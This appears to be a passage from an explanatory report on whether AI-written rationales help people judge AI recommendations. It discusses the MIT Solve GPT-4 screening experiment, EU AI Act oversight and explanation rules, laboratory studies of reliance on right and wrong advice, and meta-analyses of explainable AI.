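Another limitation is that accuracy counts all errors equally. With the better AI, the rationale prevents eight errors and causes four. If it does this by making the reviewer more willing to accept "reject" verdicts, the eight errors it prevents are false positives and the four it causes are false negatives. Madeyski and colleagues weight a false negative ten times as heavily as a false positive in abstract screening. At that ratio, the rationale would prevent 8 units of harm and cause 40. An organisation can account for this by multiplying each side of the condition by the harm done by each error on that side.

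The condition also leaves out the reviewer's time. If reading and checking a rationale added one minute per application, screening MIT Solve's 2,900 applications would take about 48 hours more than the 190 it already takes. A rationale that let reviewers finish sooner might be worth having even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Explanation, effort and error

*Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt in *Management Science*, includes effort in a mathematical model of a person advised by an AI. The AI is either reliable or just guessing. The person doesn't know which, but the explanation provides a clue. The level of explainability is the probability that the clue is correct, from 50 per cent, where it is useless, to 100 per cent, where it always reveals whether the AI is guessing.

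The reviewer uses the recommendation and the clue to form a belief about the case, then decides whether to investigate it herself. Investigating takes more effort the less certain she is at the start. If λ is her cost of paying attention, a reviewer who investigates will be right with probability

e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

She stops investigating once she is at least this confident without doing so.

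Suppose half of applications deserve to pass and a reviewer who investigates is right 80 per cent of the time. The AI is reliable on half of the applications and guesses on the rest, so it is right 75 per cent of the time overall. With these invented figures, the formulas of Boyacı and colleagues give the following results for 100 applications.

| | Useless clue (50%) | Weak clue (55%) | Strong clue (90%) |
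|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 87.5 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 18.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Effort (useless clue = 100) | 100 | 97 | 152 |

With the weak clue, a sign that the AI is reliable raises the reviewer's confidence in its recommendation from 75 to 77.5 per cent. This is still below 80, so she investigates anyway. She makes as many errors as before, with slightly less effort.

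With the strong clue, a favourable sign raises her confidence to 95 per cent and she accepts the recommendation without investigating. An unfavourable sign lowers her confidence to 55 per cent, so she has to investigate almost from the beginning, which is why her total effort rises by half. She follows far fewer wrong recommendations, but she also rejects more correct ones, partly because an AI that is guessing will often be right.

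The reviewer improves here by following the AI less. She loses little on the right recommendations, where *a* falls from 0.98 to 0.94, and gains a lot on the wrong ones, where *b* falls from 0.73 to 0.33, so the accuracy condition is satisfied. A good explanation can therefore lower the agreement rate.

*Beyond the Black Box* also predicts that explanations make more difference when the reviewer has little attention to spare, the task is complex or the stakes are low. But highly informative explanations can increase her workload when she is short of time, the case is complicated and she doubts the AI, which is when she most needs help. Written reasons could improve decisions but slow reviewers down, even if a hospital or funder introduced them to save time.

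These predictions assume that the reviewer knows how informative the explanation is. But a language model may write an equally convincing explanation whether its verdict is sound or a guess, in which case even a detailed explanation doesn't help her judge whether the verdict is right. If she treats it as strong evidence, she will accept recommendations that are right 75 per cent of the time when she could have been right 80 per cent of the time by investigating.

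### Are people owed reasons?

A rejected job applicant may deserve to know why, whether or not giving reasons makes the employer's decisions more accurate. An employer could use written reasons to choose better without ever showing them to applicants, or could explain every rejection fully and still make the same mistakes.

Faithfulness matters much more for this purpose than for a single decision. The refrigerator's rationale left out the four points lost for a short application, so the applicants might add cost figures but submit another short application and lose the same four points. Similarly, an auditor looking for discrimination could miss it if the rationales left out whatever had disadvantaged a group.

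The European Union has separate rules on human oversight and on explanation. Its AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, and its data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to hiring.

| Rule | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Employers must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. | Applies to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027 |
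| AI Act, Article 86 | People whom a decision significantly affects can ask the employer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. | Applies since 2 August 2026, with some doubt about its effect |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts significant decisions made entirely by automated means. | In force since 2018 |

The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed them. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

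Article 86 of the EU AI Act matters more than the GDPR when a person makes the final decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions people make based on an AI's output. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the amended *Article 113* postpones the section that defines them, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant could enforce the right before December 2027. Even then, the employer would owe an explanation to the applicant, and would not have to show its recruiters a rationale with every recommendation.

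Job seekers seem to want reasons. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) describes a multi-agent system designed with the help of four job seekers, one of whom complained of "the complete lack of meaningful feedback after rejections". The applicant uploads a résumé and a job description, receives a matching score with reasons, and can then ask questions. A "recruiter" agent criticises the résumé, a "mentor" agent emphasises strengths and suggests improvements, and a "moderator" agent combines their views.

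Twenty other job seekers tried the system and compared it with their past experience of hiring. They rated the system 34 per cent higher for how well its feedback helped them act, 30 per cent higher for trust and 40 per cent higher for fairness. Thirteen valued having both the recruiter's and the mentor's perspective, and nine of those found the recruiter's criticism more useful. Some of the advice was impractical, such as suggesting a doctorate to a man who had a family to support.

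The comparison favours the new system, since participants were rating a helpful tool they had just used against their memories of applying for jobs, which probably included rejections without any feedback. Bhattacharya and Verbert acknowledge that memory may have biased the ratings. More importantly, the system only estimated how well a résumé matched a job description. It couldn't explain any employer's decision because it had no information about why a recruiter had rejected anybody.

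The ratings also don't show that the feedback was correct or fair. Participants often said they trusted it because it matched their own opinion of their résumés. One tested for bias by asking whether a two-year break for childbirth would reduce a woman's chances. Such questions produced no discriminatory answers, but a résumé with such a break could still get an unfair score.

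## What happened when reviewers of real proposals were given reasons?

In spring 2024, Lane and colleagues ran an experiment at MIT Solve that tested how reviewers of real funding applications respond to an AI's verdict, with and without a written rationale. They reported the results in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In all three reports, rationales made reviewers follow the AI more often, but the reports differ on whether reviewers with rationales decided better than reviewers with no AI.

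### The reviewers and their task

The applications came from the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition for technologies that widen access to health care. Lane and colleagues picked 48 of the 531 submissions at random. The study's 228 reviewers made 3,002 decisions, so more than 60 people judged each application.

Seventy-two of the reviewers counted as experts because they had a connection with MIT Solve. Twenty were staff, and the other 52 reviewed its semi-finalists or had some other affiliation. Of the 156 non-experts, 113 were business undergraduates at the University of Washington, who took part for course credit. The remaining 43 came from an international programme for students and recent graduates from low-income families.

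Each reviewer worked under two of three conditions, in random order, and judged between 5 and 15 applications in each. With no AI, they saw the application and the five criteria. In the verdict-only, or "black-box", condition, they also saw whether the AI had passed or failed the application on each criterion. In the rationale condition, they saw the same verdicts with a written reason for each. The experiment therefore measures what written reasons add when reviewers can already see a verdict on each criterion.

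Reviewers in every condition, including the "no AI" condition, could open a tab with an AI-written summary of the application.

A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application, while MIT Solve's estimate for ordinary screening works out to about four minutes. Reviewers who rejected an application had to say which criterion it failed. Each reviewer worked alone, whereas in MIT Solve's normal process two people screen each application separately and discuss it if they disagree.

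### How GPT-4 reached its verdicts

The AI was a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, so the experiment did not test a team of agents. Lane and colleagues ran it five times on each application, once per criterion, for a total of 240 runs. Each time, the instructions contained the criterion, a description of the competition, one application from 2023 that had met the criterion, one that had failed it, and the new application. (The template that they published has the two examples under each other's headings. This is presumably a slip in the appendix, since a model that received them that way round would have learned the wrong lesson from both.)

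GPT-4 had to write its reasoning step by step and then state the probability that the application met the criterion. Because the reasoning came first, it could influence the probability, unlike the reasons in Lo and colleagues' résumé screener. Each rationale was about 200 words long.

Applications needed at least 75 per cent on each of five criteria to pass, and 20 of the 48 did. GPT-4 rejected 11 applications on one or more of the three factual criteria and the other 17 on the two criteria that require judgement (completeness and overall quality).

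The system was strict because the instructions required GPT-4 to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion, and an application had to pass on all five criteria. One that scored 95 per cent on four criteria and 70 per cent on the fifth would fail, even though GPT-4 had rated it more likely than not to meet each one. The rationale accompanying the "Fail" on the fifth criterion might even be mostly favourable.

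### What the reviewers chose

| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4, all applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 passed the application | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 rejected it | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Share of applications that reviewers passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Most of the AI's influence on reviewers came from its verdict rather than its reasons. Adding a rationale raised overall agreement by only two points, and the increase came entirely from rejections. Since GPT-4 passed 42 per cent of the applications, following it more closely meant rejecting more. Okoone also reports that reviewers accepted the AI's recommendations 67 per cent of the time, but this is the average over all three conditions and includes decisions by people who never saw a recommendation.

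Splitting the applications by GPT-4's verdict and its grounds for rejection shows the effect of the rationale more clearly. The next table gives the share of each group that reviewers passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Applications | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 11 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
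| Reject on a judgement criterion | 17 | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected an application on a judgement criterion, reviewers' rejection rate rose by 20.3 percentage points if they saw a verdict and by 31.8 points if they saw a rationale. If rationales had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. On the factual criteria, the rate rose by 22.9 points with a verdict and 19.6 points with a rationale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

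Reviewers adopted GPT-4's kind of objection as well as its verdict. Without AI, reviewers rejected the application on a judgement criterion in about one in nine decisions on the 17 applications in the bottom row. The share was about a third with a verdict and more than two fifths with a rationale.

Fok and Weld's theory implies that reasons should improve decisions most on the factual criteria. Here the rationales changed decisions most on the judgement criteria, where reviewers had the least to verify. This suggests that a rationale can influence reviewers even if they can't check it. It doesn't contradict the theory, which is about improving decisions rather than just changing them.

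Lane and colleagues attribute the contrast to the subjectivity of the criteria. They randomised who saw a rationale but could not randomise which applications GPT-4 would reject on which grounds, so another explanation is possible. Reviewers already tended to agree with the factual rejections, and the verdict alone brought agreement to 82 per cent, which left little room for a rationale to increase it. On the judgement rejections, reviewers who had seen the verdict still passed more than half, so the rationale may have mattered more simply because more people remained unconvinced. The contrast also comes from only 28 applications, despite drawing on more than 1,700 decisions, so a few unusual applications could have affected it substantially.

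### Experts, mouse clicks and time

Experts were no better than undergraduates at resisting a weak argument. When GPT-4 rejected an application on a judgement criterion, its verdict alone raised experts' rejections by 12.3 points, and a verdict with a rationale raised them by 26.6. For non-experts, the increases were 23.4 and 34.4 points. Experts seem to have responded less to the verdict alone, though that difference could be chance. The rationale added at least as much for experts (14 points) as for non-experts (11).

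When GPT-4 recommended passing an application and gave a rationale, this raised non-experts' pass rate by 16 points but experts' by only 3. Lane and colleagues also asked reviewers afterwards how much they had trusted the tool. Those who reported more trust had been more willing to follow a recommendation to pass, but trust made no clear difference to how they responded to a rationale for rejection.

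"Expert" in this experiment means someone familiar with MIT Solve. A semi-finalist reviewer may know nothing about vaccine storage, for example, so the result doesn't show how specialists would respond to a rationale about their own subject.

In a 2024 paper, Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to measure how closely reviewers engaged with an application. They had click data for 1,959 decisions, none of them by MIT Solve staff. When GPT-4 rejected an application on a factual criterion, reviewers who had a rationale and clicked more were more likely to override the rejection. Lane and colleagues interpret this as early evidence of "AI interaction expertise", a skill in questioning AI output that is separate from knowledge of the subject.

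The figures don't really support this. Among reviewers without AI, those who clicked more passed far fewer of these applications, with a coefficient on clicks of −0.394. The rationale condition added 0.285, leaving −0.109. So with a rationale, reviewers who clicked a lot still overrode GPT-4 slightly less often than those who clicked a little. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the coefficients are described as changes in probability in the table but interpreted as changes in log odds, a different scale, in the text.

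Clicks are a poor measure of scrutiny. A reviewer who rejected an application had to select the criterion it failed, which probably took an extra click, and this alone would make rejections look more engaged. Reviewers also chose how much to click, so those who already doubted an application may have opened more tabs to look for confirmation.

Reviewers with rationales spent about two and a half minutes on each application. That was an estimated two seconds less than reviewers without AI, a difference well within the margin of error. Five 200-word rationales would take most people around four minutes to read, so reviewers must have skipped most of this text or read it in place of the application. Either way, they can hardly have checked many of its claims.

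### Did the decisions get better?

For their 2024 paper, Lane and colleagues asked MIT Solve's judges to rate the 48 applications on fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. Each judge rated six randomly chosen applications, and the average rating was the benchmark. If reviewers screen well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The table shows the difference in rating points, calculated from the paper's regression results.

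| Judges' rating | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The gap was wider with either form of AI help than with none, although the evidence that rationales widened it for impact is statistically weak. Lane and colleagues concluded that reviewers given only verdicts outperformed both other groups. But the verdict-only group's lead over reviewers with rationales is small and reverses for feasibility, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference.

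This comparison was a supplementary analysis, and most of the paper was about how reviewers behaved. Lane and colleagues also emphasised reviewers' behaviour in a short conference version that year, which concluded that rationales had influenced subjective assessments and that human oversight remained crucial for those assessments. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* interpreted the results more favourably, calling generative AI a possible "source of rigor" and the rationales "particularly effective" for subjective criteria. It cited as evidence that reviewers with AI rejected more applications and that reviewers with rationales agreed with GPT-4 more often, but neither finding shows that the reviewers were more rigorous. Reviewers who rejected half the applications at random would also have been stricter than the group without AI.

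*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 3,002 decisions as the 2024 paper and argued that explanations meant to help people supervise an AI had made them rely on it more. Reviewers did better with either form of AI help than without it, but those given rationales did no better than those given only verdicts. There were also signs that rationales led reviewers to reject unconventional applications with high potential.

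In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues also report that reviewers agreed with the AI more often when its rationale was persuasive and when its assessments of the different criteria were consistent. They suggest that people treat a coherent story as a sign of a correct verdict. That may be so, but everyone who received a rationale for a given application saw the same one. A rationale may have been persuasive because the application had obvious faults, and reviewers could have been responding to those faults.

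The 2026 version is the least favourable to rationales. Its main finding, according to Wright, is that verdicts alone improved decision quality but verdicts with rationales did not. Okoone says the benchmark is now a panel of four human experts, so false negatives and false positives can be counted. Rationales reduced the false positives but "substantially" increased the false negatives. Reviewers with rationales also made fewer productive overrides, which the researchers attribute to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The timings fit this explanation, although they don't show what the reviewers were reading.

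All three accounts are consistent with reviewers doing no better with rationales than with verdicts alone. The 2024 ratings and the 2025 paper indicate that reviewers did better with rationales than with no AI, but the 2026 version indicates that they did not.

The change of benchmark could explain this, because the gap in average ratings between passed and rejected applications does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. Suppose that judges rate five applications 4 and five 3, and only the first five deserve to pass. One reviewer passes all five good applications and three weak ones. Another passes two good applications and rejects the rest. The gap is 0.625 points for both, but the first reviewer has made three false positives and the second three false negatives. If rationales turned reviewers like the first into reviewers like the second, the 2024 measure would not have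 changed.

### How strong is the case against rationales?

Compared with a verdict alone, a rationale made a clear difference only to the 17 applications that GPT-4 rejected on judgement criteria. For every 100 decisions on these applications, it produced about 11.5 more rejections. Whether that improved accuracy depends on how many of the 17 deserved to be rejected. If the effect was the same for each of them, and *k* of the 17 deserved to pass, the rationale reduced the total harm only if

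17 − *k* > *r* × *k*

where *r* is the harm done by a false negative relative to a false positive. If the two errors are equally harmful, the rationale helped as long as no more than eight of the 17 deserved to pass. If a false negative is twice as harmful, the limit is five. At the ten-to-one ratio that Madeyski and colleagues use for abstract screening, it is one.

This suggests how verdicts could have helped while rationales did not. GPT-4 may have been right about most of the applications it passed and most of those it rejected on factual criteria, but wrong about half or more of the other 17. Verdicts moved reviewers towards GPT-4's decisions on all 48 applications, so they would have prevented more errors than they caused. Rationales moved reviewers further only on those 17, where GPT-4 was least reliable.

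The panel's judgments determine how many of the 17 deserved to pass, but the panel had only four people, and experts often disagree on such questions. How lenient the panel was matters even more than its size. Reviewers without AI passed 68 per cent of the applications, while MIT Solve normally rejects about half. If the panel was as lenient as those reviewers, almost anything that made people stricter would have increased false negatives. Wright and Okoone do not report how many applications the panel would have passed.

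MIT Solve might also find some of these false negatives acceptable. In interviews, its screeners said that people often give an application the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it. Lane and colleagues point out that the organisation may not be able to do this for long, because it can send only so many applications to the next stage. It could therefore be reasonable to reject an application even if the panel thought it was good enough to advance.

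Finding an improvement with verdicts but not with rationales also does not show that rationales did worse than verdicts. The two effects could be almost equal, with one just large enough to be statistically significant and the other just too small. The increase in false negatives is better evidence of harm, but neither Wright nor Okoone says how large it was.

GPT-4's strictness limits how far the result applies to reasons in general. It was told to look for applications to screen out, so it gave reviewers many arguments for rejection. A more lenient system might have persuaded reviewers to pass weak applications. Some evidence points the other way, since a rationale for passing an application had no more effect than a bare "pass", even though reviewers were still rejecting 12 per cent of these applications. Lane and colleagues suspect that people give more weight to negative information.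 They also acknowledge that the AI applied tougher standards than the reviewers did, and that people might respond differently to an AI whose judgements were closer to their own.

The time limit probably made the rationales look worse than they would in slower work. Reviewers with two and a half minutes have to take most of a rationale on trust. Given half an hour, they could use it to find the relevant page of the application and check the claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about quick first-round screening than about later rounds, which Okoone says the researchers want to test separately. But quick first-round screening is where organisations have the most applications to get through and the strongest reason to use AI.

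Half of the 228 reviewers were undergraduates on a business course, though Wright and Okoone both wrongly describe all of them as experienced. This is less of a problem than it first appears, because the experts' decisions moved in the same direction and by about as much. It is still unclear whether experts were any better at choosing which rationales to follow, because the 2024 results on expertise show how often each group passed or rejected applications, but not how often each group was right.

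The model's age matters more. GPT-4 was available to the public in 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced it. With a model that was right about 15 of the 17 applications, the same increase in compliance would have been beneficial, at least if the two errors were equally harmful. But a stronger model might write more convincing rationales for the verdicts it still got wrong, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

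The experiment by Lane and colleagues also can't show what several agents would have changed, because every rationale came from one model working alone. An audit agent might have removed claims that the application did not support, and averaging several models might have corrected some of the wrong rejections before any reviewer saw them. Lane and colleagues suggest that future systems combine assessments from several models, partly so that reviewers don't depend on a single one.

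## Do reasons help people tell right advice from wrong?

The MIT Solve results are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows for certain which applications deserved to pass. Laboratory experiments use tasks with known answers, so researchers can measure separately how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. If reasons help people tell good advice from bad, people should follow right advice more often relative to wrong advice. If both rates rise together, people may only have become more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it is right.

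### Predicting incomes and exam results

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online and assigned each to one of two prediction tasks. Half read a table of facts about an adult, such as age, education and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than a certain amount. The other half read about a secondary-school student and judged whether the student had passed a course. Everybody also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in 72 to 76 per cent of the income cases and 67 to 69 per cent of the student cases.

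A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a rationale that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and participants could answer only once it was complete. After some practice, each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered the predictions that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately and become worse at knowing when they were right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), and neither did the match between confidence and accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03). People with neutral rationales followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only its predictions. The increase for mildly persuasive rationales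 fell just short of significance, and the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

The other analyses were exploratory, so their results are more likely to be flukes. In one, Marusich and colleagues compared how often people followed GPT-4o's right and wrong predictions. They show the rates in a chart but don't give the numbers. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Rationales narrowed this gap, raising the follow rate for wrong predictions by at least as much as for right ones.

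That still doesn't explain why accuracy stayed flat. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and people follow both its right and its wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, they should make two more correct decisions in every 100. So either reliance on wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as reliance on right ones, or accuracy improved by a point or two and the experiment was too small to detect it.

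A second exploratory analysis counted the people who were more accurate than the AI. Their share was 30.0 per cent with predictions alone, 31.2 per cent with neutral rationales, 22.5 per cent with mildly persuasive rationales and 23.8 per cent with extremely persuasive ones. Each group had 80 people, so each persuasive group had five to seven fewer such people than the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

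Third, people took longest to answer after an extremely persuasive rationale. The timer started only when the whole text was on the screen, so every group that received rationales spent more time than was recorded.

Fok and Weld's theory would predict little benefit from rationales here. The facts in the table are not enough to determine whether a student passed, so people cannot use a rationale about those facts to verify the answer.

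### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose problems that people can solve by reasoning alone. Their participants were university students with science and technology backgrounds, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map showing which parts of the image most affected the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after students saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw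 the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

The explanations made students more confident but not more accurate. The order of the steps may have contributed, since people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their answer.

The other two experiments showed each student everything at once. Cohen and colleagues assigned 20 students to each form of support and chose ten problems, six that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. One experiment used more of the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with answers and rationales from GPT-5.

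| Task and form of support | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer with AI rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer with AI rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: answer with expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
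| Logic: answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The "corrected" column gives the rate of productive overrides. With more than two options, the student has to find the right answer as well as reject the AI's wrong one. Accuracy is 0.6 times the first rate plus 0.4 times the second.

Students without AI answered 24.6 per cent of the puzzles correctly. The four groups with AI, including one that saw only the AI's answer, scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences between them.

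Students who saw probabilities corrected 30 of the 80 wrong answers they encountered, and students who read rationales corrected 13. But across all the groups with AI, the differences in correction rates were not quite significant (p = 0.055). If the form of support made no difference, about one experiment in 18 would produce differences at least this large, and the usual threshold for significance is one in 20. The result doesn't establish that rationales made errors harder to spot, but it also gives little reason to think they didn't.

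A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two groups had different AIs. The answers with rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on puzzles of this kind. Cohen and colleagues picked problems to give each AI six right answers and four wrong ones, so the wrong answers differed too, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot. Its probabilities were also often spread over several options, a sign to students that its answer was uncertain. On the logic questions, where GPT-5 often reported very high confidence in wrong answers, the probabilities did not improve accuracy.

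Students could have made better use of DCNet's warnings. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent under a simple rule that used DCNet's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise.

On the logic questions, by contrast, GPT-5's rationales raised accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that students would have scored by accepting every answer. Students followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, so greater compliance cannot explain the improvement. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a written rationale can help people tell right advice from wrong. Even so, students with rationales left more than half of GPT-5's mistakes uncorrected.

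The experiment is also small. Every student faced the same four wrong answers, and the group with rationales corrected them in 38 of 80 cases, compared with 22 of 80 in the group without. If the rationale for just one question gave away the mistake, that question could account for most of the difference.

Rationales helped with logic but not with shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because words suit a verbal argument, whereas a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. That fits the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check an explanation only if checking takes little effort. But the two experiments also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause.

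A difference in the models' instructions may matter more. For the puzzles, Claude had to explain the choice it thought best, while for the logic questions, GPT-5 had to write a sentence or two about each of the four options. A student whose AI picked the wrong option could therefore also read about the right one, and perhaps notice that the case against it was weak. A reviewer doesn't have that opportunity if the screening rationale contains only reasons to reject.

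### Does the content of the text matter?

A rationale might affect people simply because it is there. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this idea on language models instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales and also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements in all.

The models assessed a statistical program's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and usually a table of SHAP values showing how much each input had contributed. The rationale described that table in words. The results below show the models' accuracy with and without the rationale.

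| What the models had to judge | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| How large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a second test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| How the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| How large the error was, after five worked examples with or without rationales | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Whether a forecast from ordinary inputs was reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
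| Whether a forecast from corrupted inputs was reliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant, though three favour the rationale and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest benefit. In the second test, some judgements came with a rationale written about a different week. Accuracy was 45.8 per cent with these irrelevant texts, about the same as with the real ones. Confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without a text to 3.95 with a real rationale and 3.90 with an irrelevant one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that a text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the increase from irrelevant texts was of borderline significance (p = 0.051).

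For the last row, they altered the record of past consumption to show low use in cold weeks and high use in warm weeks, which made the forecasts wrong. The rationales correctly reported which inputs had produced each forecast but contained no warning that those inputs might be wrong, so a faithful rationale can make a bad recommendation look sound.

Lukassen and colleagues say that the rationales reduced the models' ability to spot unreliable forecasts. Their figures support a slightly different conclusion. Without rationales, the models called 95 per cent of the good forecasts and 70 per cent of the corrupted ones reliable. With rationales, they called 98.3 and 85 per cent reliable. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes by calculating

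d′ = z(share of good cases called good) − z(share of bad cases called good)

where *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell good from bad at all. Here it is about 1.1 both with and without rationales. The models could tell the forecasts apart about as well as before, but they had become readier to call any forecast reliable.

The harm from rationales depends on how common bad forecasts are. When half the forecasts are corrupted, rationales lower accuracy from 62.5 to about 57 per cent. When fewer than about 18 per cent are corrupted, the same change in behaviour raises accuracy, because the models mistake fewer good forecasts for bad ones.

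Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment had no human readers, so it could not test this.

### The average over many experiments

An experiment with 20 people in each group can easily mislead, so researchers combine several in a meta-analysis. They convert each result to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations, with 999 observations. Accuracy was on average 0.07 standard deviations higher with explanations, but the margin of error ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the researchers could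 not tell whether explanations helped or harmed.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) draws on much more data, with 7,706 participants in the comparison. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.16. If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about 0.9 points. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer.

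Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The average benefit was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk group, the overall benefit falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

There are fewer large benefits and harms behind the average than one might expect. Five of the 68 comparisons account for most of the variation between experiments. Without them, the results are fairly consistent and the average benefit is 0.10. Haag also found no significant difference between feature lists, similar examples and counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change to get a different result. None of these is quite the same as a paragraph written by a language model, so the meta-analysis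 is only indirect evidence about rationales.

### Mushrooms, factory parts and fake reviews

Some experiments found clear improvements. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) had 328 visitors at an Austrian art festival hunt for mushrooms in an artificial indoor forest. A tablet app suggested what each mushroom was, based on a photograph, and the visitors decided whether it was edible or poisonous. Those who also saw visual explanations made better decisions than those who saw only the app's suggestions. They did not report significantly more trust in the app, so the improvement does not seem to have come only from greater trust.

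The experiment was one of a series. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* describes an earlier online version with 410 people, and *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* concludes from three studies that visual explanations can make people's trust more appropriate and their decisions more accurate. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports an experiment with 501 people in which photographs of similar mushrooms helped more than heat maps or a display of the visual concepts the AI had detected.

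Photographs plausibly help because they can give a person a specific reason to doubt the app, such as when it calls a mushroom edible but the edible mushrooms it shows for comparison look quite different. Most people also know little about mushrooms, so the photographs tell them something new.

Explanations can also help people who know the task well. Senoner and colleagues gave factory workers either an AI's verdict alone or the verdict with a heat map, and the median error rate was five times lower with the heat map. Radiologists also did better with heat maps. A mark on an image shows an expert where to look, and the expert can then judge whether the suspected defect is real. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an experiment with expert dermatologists and found that explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone.

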